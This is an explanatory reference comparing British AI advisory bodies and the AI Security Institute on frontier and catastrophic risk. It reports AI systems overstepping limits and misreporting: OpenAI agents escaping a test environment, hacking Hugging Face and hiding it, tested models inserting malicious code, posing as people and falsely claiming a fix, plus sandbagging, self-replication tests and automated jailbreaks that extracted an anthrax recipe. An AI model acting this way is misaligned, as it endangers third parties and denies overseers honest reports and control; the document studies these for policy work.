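# How Government Advisory Bodies on AI Treat Frontier and Catastrophic Risk: A Comparison Across Countries

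## Kinds of advisory body and what counts as catastrophic risk

Governments take advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from several kinds of public body. Much of that advice concerns jobs, schools and public services, but some concerns frontier AI and the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Advisers in different countries treat the chance of catastrophe very differently, and some do not mention it.

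*The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) lists the usual forms of scientific advice to governments: individual scientists, councils or committees, in-house research agencies, and academies. For frontier AI, the most important are chief scientists, advisory councils, and AI safety institutes, which are a new kind of in-house agency.

### Chief scientists and advisory councils

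A chief scientist, with a supporting office, gives a government scientific advice across all subjects. Britain has a well-developed version of the post. The government usually recruits a leading scientist from outside, and according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, no statute creates the role or fixes its scope. Under the UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, the holder reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and advises the prime minister and Cabinet on request and unprompted. The staff work in a separate office, the Government Office for Science, whose *About us* page lists work such as rapid technology assessments, long-range foresight, expert round tables, and the scientific panel that advises ministers in an emergency. A chief scientist can raise an issue with a prime minister but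 cannot order a company to do anything. The office also has to divide its time between AI and other subjects, such as climate change, engineering biology and emergencies.

An advisory council is a group of appointed outside members who advise a government through reports and meetings, usually with few staff. The United States has unusually detailed rules for such groups. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 federal committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58 per cent of them and presidential directives 3 per cent. A committee must file a charter that sets out its mission, generally open its meetings to the public, and have a membership "fairly balanced" in viewpoint. It relies on staff whom an agency lends or whom it can afford to hire.

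The governing statute, the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), makes the committees' function "advisory only" and leaves every decision to officials. The only pressure it puts on officials is a requirement that, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, the president or a delegate send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The statute does not cover committees that advise the CIA or subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. These rules are American, and a council in another country may meet in private and have no duty to publish a report.

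### The AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, normally without power to regulate. The model spread from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the summit's joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed to develop, among other things, tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". Britain and the United States announced institutes that month. Japan followed in February 2024, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had such an institute or a similar body.

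The idea predates the summit, which gave it momentum. Britain announced a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023, and that taskforce later became its institute. In 2021, the European Union had already begun designing an institution to govern AI. Both dates come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

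Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find the same features in all three. Each is a technical institution inside government, under a science, commerce or economy ministry, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do in areas such as cyberattack or chemical and biological misuse. Their research, standards work, and cooperation with companies and other governments grow out of those tests.

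Despite their similarities, the institutes differed greatly in capacity. Araujo and colleagues report funding of £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for 2024/25 for the American one, but could not establish a figure for Japan's. Only the British institute had by then published substantial results from evaluations, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues also record critics' complaints that the institutes concentrate on one corner of AI policy at the expense of matters such as fairness and bias, that they duplicate existing standards bodies, and that closeness to the companies may compromise their impartiality. The study describes the institutes as they were in 2024; Britain's, for example, has since become the AI Security Institute.

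### Where advice stops and regulation begins

An adviser tells a government how large a risk is or what to do about it but, unlike a regulator, can't make anybody comply. Food scandals, above all the outbreak of mad cow disease in the 1990s, taught European institutions to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Before then, according to Allegra, the same institutions normally did both, and they often hid scientific uncertainty from the public. In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority now assesses the risk and the European Commission decides how to manage it.

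In AI the clearest contrast is between the EU's AI Office and the institutes. The AI Office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions, as Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet point out in *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post for the OECD. The British institute neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. So when British ministers decided in October 2026 that serious AI incidents and near misses needed a reporting system, they turned to legislation, a set of amendments to a cyber security bill described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

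The line is less clear in practice. A technical body's standards can become part of binding rules, and a company may let a government tester examine its models partly because it fears a stricter law if it refuses. A 2015 OECD report, which Piotrowski covered for the news site SciDev.Net, found that science advisory bodies usually think their role ends once they have given their advice, and do not comment on the policy that follows. An adviser's silence after a government ignores a warning is therefore weak evidence of what the adviser thinks.

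### The risks

Catastrophic risk means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of essential services, or humanity losing control of its future. An epidemic caused by an engineered virus would qualify, as would an attack that shut down a country's electricity and water for weeks. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would not, however much money it cost. The governments at Bletchley accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories included Britain, the United States, France, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and the EU. An advisory body in any of these places that later omits catastrophic risk does so even though its government has acknowledged it.

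Which models count as "frontier" changes as AI improves. In tests by the British institute, AI models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's science and technology ministry. Advice about "the most advanced models" can therefore go out of date.

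Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, for example in cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. In biology, the worry is that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. According to the same ministry release, AI systems now help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, gave a similar warning in April 2026 about tasks such as pathogen design, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses as its biosecurity example.

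Loss of control means AI systems acting against what their operators want in ways that people cannot reliably notice, correct or stop. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, describes a small instance from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes a far more serious form, in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible.

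Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. For example, a model might design the next model, write the training code, run the tests and correct the faults, while the company's staff only approve the spending. The worry is that several generations could pass before anyone understood what the latest model could do. This would make both misuse and loss of control harder to prevent, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

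Experts disagree about how likely the gravest outcomes are. In the international report, their views on loss of control range from "implausible" to likely enough to deserve attention. Part of the dispute is about what future AI systems will be able to do. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says a system would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down. Anyone who doubts that AI systems will acquire all of these abilities has good reason to doubt the scenario. Rough reports a further dispute over whether superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans, is possible and whether anyone could control it.

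The summer's incidents are evidence that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but they do not show whether an agent could do so on a scale that nobody could reverse. Some of the disagreement is also about priorities. Two advisers might both put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred, and one would conclude that a danger of that size needs a full-time team, while the other would assign the same few staff to biased medical software that is hurting patients now.

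### Five questions and four levels

The comparison covers who appoints each body, what money and staff it has, what access it has to AI models, who controls what it publishes, and which risks it lists. Whoever picks the members can determine much of the advice in advance. American law addresses this danger with provisions meant to protect a committee's judgment from inappropriate influence by the authority that appoints it. Money and staff determine whether a body can investigate anything itself or only discuss what others have found.

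Access matters most for pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it. Testers may see only the model's answers, as a customer would, or they may be able to examine its inner workings. Access can also lapse if it depends on goodwill. The British institute receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from the institute pending a US review. A minister announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation.

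Control over publication varies just as widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), governments nominated its advisory panel, but its independent experts had full discretion over the content. An official who needs a minister's clearance for every page lacks that discretion and may know a good deal that is never published.

The answers to these questions describe an advisory body. A four-level scale created for this reference then describes how the body treats a given risk.

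| Level | What places a body there |
|---|---|
| Absent | Its published work does not mention the risk |
| Named only | It lists or discusses the risk, even to dismiss it, with no work behind the mention |
| Studied | It devotes staff, tests or a report to the risk |
| Urged | It puts the risk to its government as a reason to act |

Each body is rated at the highest level it reaches. A body can reach "urged" without doing its own studies, since a council with two staff may press a minister based on other people's experiments. A body can also study a risk for years and urge nothing. For example, the British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing, but the ministry stated that the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. The scale measures how much attention a body gives a risk, not whether its judgment is correct. If the sceptics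 are right about loss of control, a body rated "named only" may have judged that risk well. The ratings are based on public documents, so "absent" can also mean that a body's work on a risk is secret.

This report rates misuse and loss of control separately. Only severe misuse counts, meaning weapons and attacks on essential services, so work on fraud alone does not raise a body's rating. Recursive self-improvement counts only under loss of control, and only where a body raises it as a threat to human oversight.

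A single rating for misuse and loss of control would mislead because bodies often address one and neglect the other, and because the two call for different evidence and remedies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers them in separate sections of its chapter on risks, with cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. When Britain renamed its institute, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's focus. All of these are misuse, but by May 2024 the institute had also tested whether models could act on their own in ways that people might find hard to control. A single rating could therefore lead readers to think that the institute works only on misuse, or that the ministry's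 list includes loss of control.

An invented case illustrates the method. A science minister appoints twelve professors and executives to a National Technology Council, lends them three civil servants, and reserves the right to delay their reports. The council has no access to unreleased models. Its first report is forty pages long, mostly about skills and productivity. One chapter presents tests that the council commissioned from a university, in which students with a chatbot planned a dangerous virus experiment better than students without one. In the same chapter, the council asks the minister to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. A single sentence elsewhere reads, "Some researchers fear that AI will escape human control, but we consider this speculative."

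The council's rating for misuse is "urged" because it told the minister about a danger and recommended a measure against it. Its rating for loss of control is "named only" because it dismissed that risk in a sentence, without having studied it. A joint rating of "urged" would be wrong about loss of control, and an average would be wrong about both. Misuse would drop to "studied" if the council had left out its request about DNA suppliers. Loss of control would rise to "studied" if the council had given one of its civil servants three months to examine how AI agents escape test environments, even if the resulting paper had concluded that the danger was remote.

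## Britain's scientific advisers: the Government Office for Science and the Alan Turing Institute

The Government Office for Science and the Alan Turing Institute have both written at length about frontier AI, but only the first is an official adviser. Since 2023, the Office, which supports the chief scientist, has described what might go wrong and largely left the response to ministers. The Institute, a research institute outside government, called in September 2026 for binding rules against risks it considers catastrophic.

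### The chief adviser and the Office

The Government Office for Science is administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but describes itself as "operationally independent". The Government Chief Scientific Adviser leads the Office and, according to the Institute for Government, reports to both the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary. Professor Dame Angela McLean held the post when the Office published its latest AI scenarios in June 2026. The Office also supports the Council for Science and Technology, an independent advisory body.

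The adviser can give advice without being asked, so the Office can take up a subject based on its own view of what is coming as well as in response to a minister's question. The adviser may also warn a prime minister in private, and published papers would not show such a warning.

### The 2023 paper on future risks

The Office's fullest public treatment of catastrophic risk is *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Between April and September 2023, staff reviewed existing research and consulted more than 50 experts. The staff ran no tests of their own and noted that people without access to models in development would struggle to monitor those models' capabilities.

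The paper sets out five scenarios for 2030. To build them, the Office combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a method for working out which combinations of uncertain factors could plausibly occur together. It varied five factors: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Over 30 experts from industry and academia contributed, as did many government departments.

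| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers combine AI systems into highly capable autonomous agents | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, accidents, and terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Large technology firms sell narrow but effective systems that automate work | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
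| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers, some in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable systems | Fraud, voice cloning and espionage on a scale that authorities struggle to handle |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do almost any cognitive task | Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is concealing its abilities, and it may be able to improve itself |
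| AI disappoints | Systems still make mistakes and usually need close supervision | Disillusioned investors, unsound decisions and some misuse |

The Office left out any largely benign future and any new government intervention so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each scenario. The scenarios therefore do not show how likely a bad outcome is. Only "Unpredictable advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a knife edge" clearly involve catastrophic risk. The other three describe harms that could be severe without risking mass deaths or a loss of human control.

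The Office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a future AI system could threaten humanity's survival (an existential risk) if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that conflict with human interests) or poorly controlled. It added that many experts thought such an outcome very unlikely. Read strictly, the finding is a weak claim, since evidence can rarely rule out what an unbuilt technology might do.

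The paper is more useful on the conditions for such a disaster. An AI model would have to receive or gain some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to manipulate those systems while defeating people's efforts to stop it. The Office described three ways in which this might come about:

- A self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and prevents them from correcting it or switching it off.
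- One company pulls so far ahead that its model controls or underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- People hand more and more critical systems to AI until they depend irreversibly on something they do not understand.

Experts told the Office that these outcomes would be more likely if an AI system had certain abilities, such as acting autonomously, copying itself to escape shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, behaving differently when tested, and improving itself. There were no agreed measures of these abilities, and the experts disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable way to shut such a system down.

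The Office also argued that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones would be "inefficient", because work on today's harms is likely to be good preparation for some future risks. This argument is persuasive for fraud and cyberattacks, which may simply grow, but less so for a system that resists shutdown, because reducing bias in a chatbot teaches little about how to contain such a system.

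### The discussion paper for the summit

The Office's work was an annex to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a broader discussion paper also from October 2023. Officials wrote the paper for the Bletchley summit, and eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on it. The government said the paper did not represent its policy. The dangers highlighted in its summary were misuse, harm to society, and loss of control.

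The chapter on loss of control in the UK government's *Frontier AI* has one part on people increasingly handing control to misaligned systems and another on systems that actively reduce human control. A House of Lords Library briefing gives reasons why each might happen. People may give up control because AI decisions are too fast or complex to check, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because competitors are automating. Systems may undermine control because someone designed them to, or because their behaviour conflicts with what people intended.

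The two 2023 papers differ in emphasis. The discussion paper, by its own account, concentrated on evidence for risks, although it acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. The Office gave more space to such doubts, and observed that many of the experts who expected AGI in the near future had a commercial interest in it. The discussion paper also named a loss of trust in AI as the "overarching risk", because it would deny people the technology's benefits. A government that gives this reason for studying catastrophe has less cause to slow development than one that mainly fears the catastrophe.

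The discussion paper concluded that Britain needed more research, and later policy was consistent with that. Britain set up its safety institute but refrained from regulating how companies develop frontier AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation.

### What events have overtaken

Both papers are now out of date, most of all in their description of AI agents. In 2023 the UK government reported that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

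The Office foresaw capable agents, but its scenario put the breakthrough in the late 2020s and credited it to open-source developers who had moved ahead of the large laboratories. The policy problem in that scenario was how to hold scattered developers to account across borders. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from an internal evaluation at OpenAI, which raised the question of what a large company may do with a model before release. None of the Office's five scenarios centres on an escape from a developer's own tests.

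The technical assumptions in "AI disappoints" also look dated, because the AI systems it describes struggle with tasks that take several steps. The scenario's economic assumptions could still prove right, since capable AI can disappoint investors if businesses find it hard to use.

Other parts of the 2023 work have held up better. The experts who spoke to the Office that year gave dates for the first AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. Prime Minister Andy Burnham therefore overstated the surprise when he said that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", in remarks that his office released in November 2026, as Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports. The government already had forecasts of fast progress,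 but the full range was so wide that it gave ministers little reason to prepare for one date over another.

### The Office's scenarios of 2026 and the national risk register

The Government Office for Science returned to the subject in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it again said was not a statement of government policy. The report gives 2025 as the publication date of the earlier full set of scenarios, although the 2023 paper had included short versions and promised a fuller report "shortly". If that date is right, the full set appeared about two years into the seven-year period it covered.

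In her foreword to the Government Office for Science report, McLean wrote that AI would clearly have "a profound impact by 2030". She wanted departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, so that one ministry does not plan for rapid change while another assumes very little. The report again has five scenarios, which range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI that drives large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The Office's foresight team offers to help departments apply them.

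The Office's 2023 paper is enough to rate it as "studied" for both misuse and loss of control. The paper examined bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and systems that evade human oversight, and it considered self-improvement as one route to losing control. It listed possible safeguards, such as compulsory reporting of large training runs, but stated that it was not a policy paper and did not set out policy responses. Asking departments to plan for several futures in a scenario exercise also falls short of urging ministers to act on one danger.

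The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over a long period. Unlike a pandemic, AI did not get its own emergency scenario. That classification suits a gradual loss of jobs or trust better than an AI agent that breaks into a computer network in a weekend. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by October 2026 ministers were also preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

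### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, is a charity that five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder that provides its core grant, founded in 2015. It is not part of government, though its public money and its title of national institute for data science and AI can make it look that way. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrongly described it as set up "to manage AI developments in Britain". Ministers may read its work, but unlike the chief adviser, it has no standing duty to advise the Cabinet.

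Some Turing staff nevertheless write for government. The institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) exists to inform British security policy. In 2023 it produced a guide for policymakers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. The guide carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily the Turing's. CETaS also works on questions other than catastrophic risk. In April 2026 it argued that breakthroughs in frontier AI would come from a mixture of techniques and that Britain should stop looking only at larger models, according to Horton's *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026).

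The Turing made its most direct statement on catastrophic risk in *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*, published on 23 September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, it prioritises five threats: AI-assisted cyberattacks, damage to democracy, misaligned systems, people losing real control over AI, and the use of AI to cause chemical or biological harm. The Turing's researchers claim a "broad consensus" that catastrophic risk from AI is a realistic possibility in the near to medium term. They add that existing systems already show risky behaviour, so the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

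They do, however, consider superintelligence a "realistic possibility" within five years, as NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* reports. The Turing describes how people could lose control without machines rebelling. As AI improves, keeping a person in charge starts to slow decisions or worsen measured results, which tempts organisations to remove the person. The Turing counts human control as meaningful only if decision-makers can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. By that standard, an official who approves an AI system's plan without being able to evaluate it has already lost meaningful control.

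Neither Qazinform nor NDTV mentions a survey or a count of experts behind the "broad consensus". The closest independent check is MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends. This partly supports the Turing's claim. However, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting mass deaths or a loss of human control.

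The claim's wording also makes agreement easier. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in fifty and someone who puts it at one in two can both call it a realistic possibility, though they would probably support very different laws. The claim is best read as evidence that many experts no longer dismiss the risk, not as an estimate of its size.

The tone has changed since 2023, when Anthony Cohn, who led the Turing's work on foundation models, told the Science Media Centre that existential risks were "certainly not imminent". He was giving his own view, and he was speaking of threats to humanity's survival, a narrower category than catastrophic risk. Even then, he wanted governments to begin negotiating an international framework for regulation.

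In its 2026 paper, the Turing asks governments for binding rules, common safety standards, and international systems for testing and verification. Qazinform reports that the institute wants checks to cover the people, organisations and processes around a model as well as the model itself. It also wants research into containment, and calls the AI "kill switch" a metaphor that engineers have yet to turn into a proven solution. A law requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down would be hard to enforce until scientists establish what evidence would show that a shutdown works. The Turing plans a major research programme on these same security risks, so its claims about research needs deserve close scrutiny, though this interest has less bearing on the case for regulation.

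Two months later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view of the law. They identified ten gaps, including no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop dangerous activity.

The Turing is rated "urged" for both misuse and loss of control because it told governments that weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human authority were reasons for binding rules. Its chief executive, George Williamson, said that technology companies should not lead the debate alone, or base it on the most extreme scenarios, and that enough was known about many serious risks to act, according to a translation of his remarks by the Russian state outlet Вести.Ру (*Институт Тьюринга*, 2026). *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October he argued that Britain needs its own AI because another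 country could cut off the foreign systems on which it depends.

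## Britain's AI Security Institute

The Government Office for Science noted in 2023 that outsiders could barely follow what unreleased AI models could do. To find out, staff at the AI Security Institute test models from the leading developers, often before release, and tell ministers what they learn. They need the companies' consent, because no British law obliges a developer to share a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that the institute had not tested. In late November the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

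### From taskforce to Security Institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even them. That year the government set up an expert team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November Sunak announced at the Bletchley summit that it would become the AI Safety Institute.

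*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the institute four subjects to study: how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, how AI might harm society (for example through biased decisions), how well a system's protections worked, and loss of control. The last included whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. The paper also raised the possibility that AI systems would help create more powerful ones.

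Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and ways AI could undermine human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Ten days later he wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

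| Risk | Founding remit, 2023 | After the renaming, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Kept, with closer ties to the security agencies |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Included among harms to society | Dropped |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a separate subject | Added, as criminal misuse |
| Other effects on society | Included | Missing from Kyle's list, though some research continued |

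The change was smaller in practice than the speech implied. Ten months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still covered people's use of AI for emotional support.

Critics objected to the new direction for different reasons. Some commentators quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* thought "security" was too narrow a word for the harms AI can do. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, warning that frontier models bring their own cyber weaknesses into military systems. The first complaint is fair about bias but does not apply to loss of control, which Kyle kept on the list while telling the same audience that Britain rejected "the doomsayers".

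### Place in government, staff and money

The institute describes itself on its website as a startup inside government, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its leaders have moved between the institute, Downing Street and the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026, and he and Nate Burnikell signed the letter to the prime minister as directors that November.

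Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. While she held both posts, the institute's findings had a direct route to the prime minister that published reports would not show.

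The institute has £360 million in government backing and had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express' longer reprint of the same New York Times article. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Mint, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, several times that of its American counterpart. Britain's November 2026 Budget includes another £500 million, part of which will pay for frontier AI testing, but that sum also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the government did not announce the institute's share.

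### How a test works

A test under a voluntary agreement runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer gives the institute access to a model, usually before release.
2. Staff decide what to look for. The AI Security Institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced models make them worse.
3. Testers measure what the model can do, and a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get past its safeguards.
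4. The institute sends the results to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back.
5. The institute publishes some of its findings and works with the security agencies on the threats it has identified.

A New York Times reporter watched the third step. Four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it produced a recipe. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

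The developer therefore sees the results early, and the public sees a selection of them later, sometimes within days. The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, six days after the company announced it in April 2026. Developers also publish some of the results themselves. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for several 2026 models listed multiple weaknesses discovered by the British testers but none discovered by CAISI, the American centre.

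The institute cannot block a release, so a developer that receives a bad result decides for itself whether to fix the fault, delay the model or release it anyway. The institute's influence over that decision comes from the quality of its evidence, the threat of embarrassment, and the developer's wish to say that a government has checked its model.

### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together two years of testing. DSIT announced that models could complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent two years earlier. The first model to complete an expert-level cyber task, which can require ten years' experience, did so in 2025. In biology and chemistry, AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge.

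Testers searched for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A safeguard that takes hours to break will deter a casual user but may not deter a well-funded group, particularly because freely downloadable models were by then only four to eight months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than before, according to external data that the institute cited. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its protections without the developer watching.

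Because nobody can safely stage a loss of control, the institute tested abilities that could contribute to one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes autonomy tests covering basic skills that dangerous abilities would build on, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. Success in the self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models could also underperform on purpose when testers told them to, and a model that hides its abilities can make an evaluation worthless.

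The 60 per cent figure describes simplified tasks in a controlled setting, not the chance of a real escape, which would require a model to succeed at many steps in a row while people tried to stop it. If an escape took five independent steps and the model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that none of the models tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind.

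That reassurance lasted about eight months. In 2026 the institute ran cyber tests that gave unreleased models access to the live internet. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* reports that models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to insert malicious code into real software and posed as real people to do so. When testers asked one model about its behaviour, it called the behaviour a mistake and falsely said it had fixed it. According to Eastern Eye, nobody had instructed the models to launch attacks, invent identities or hide their actions.

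These tests are better evidence about control than the earlier ones because they recorded what models did as well as what they could do. However, they were designed to measure hacking ability, so the models were already working on hacking problems when they overstepped. That is very different from a model developing a hostile plan on its own, though the difference may matter little to an operator who has lost track of an agent on the internet. The tests also exposed strangers to the models' behaviour, which raises a question about how safely the testers work.

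Cyber results in 2026 also showed faster progress. In April the institute found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). That month, ministers warned companies that AI was becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise.

The Trends Report had estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had cut its estimate to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to more than five times, so a defence plan written in 2025 using the slower estimate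 would have been badly out of date a year later.

### The 2026 dispute over access

The institute needs models to test for all of this work, and until September 2026 it had unusual access to them. It was the only government body outside the United States to test the original Mythos. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in ITPro's *Reports* that pre-release access was "really, really unique" to Britain and the United States.

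On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported the omission, and its government sources saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons. De Zoete then confirmed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

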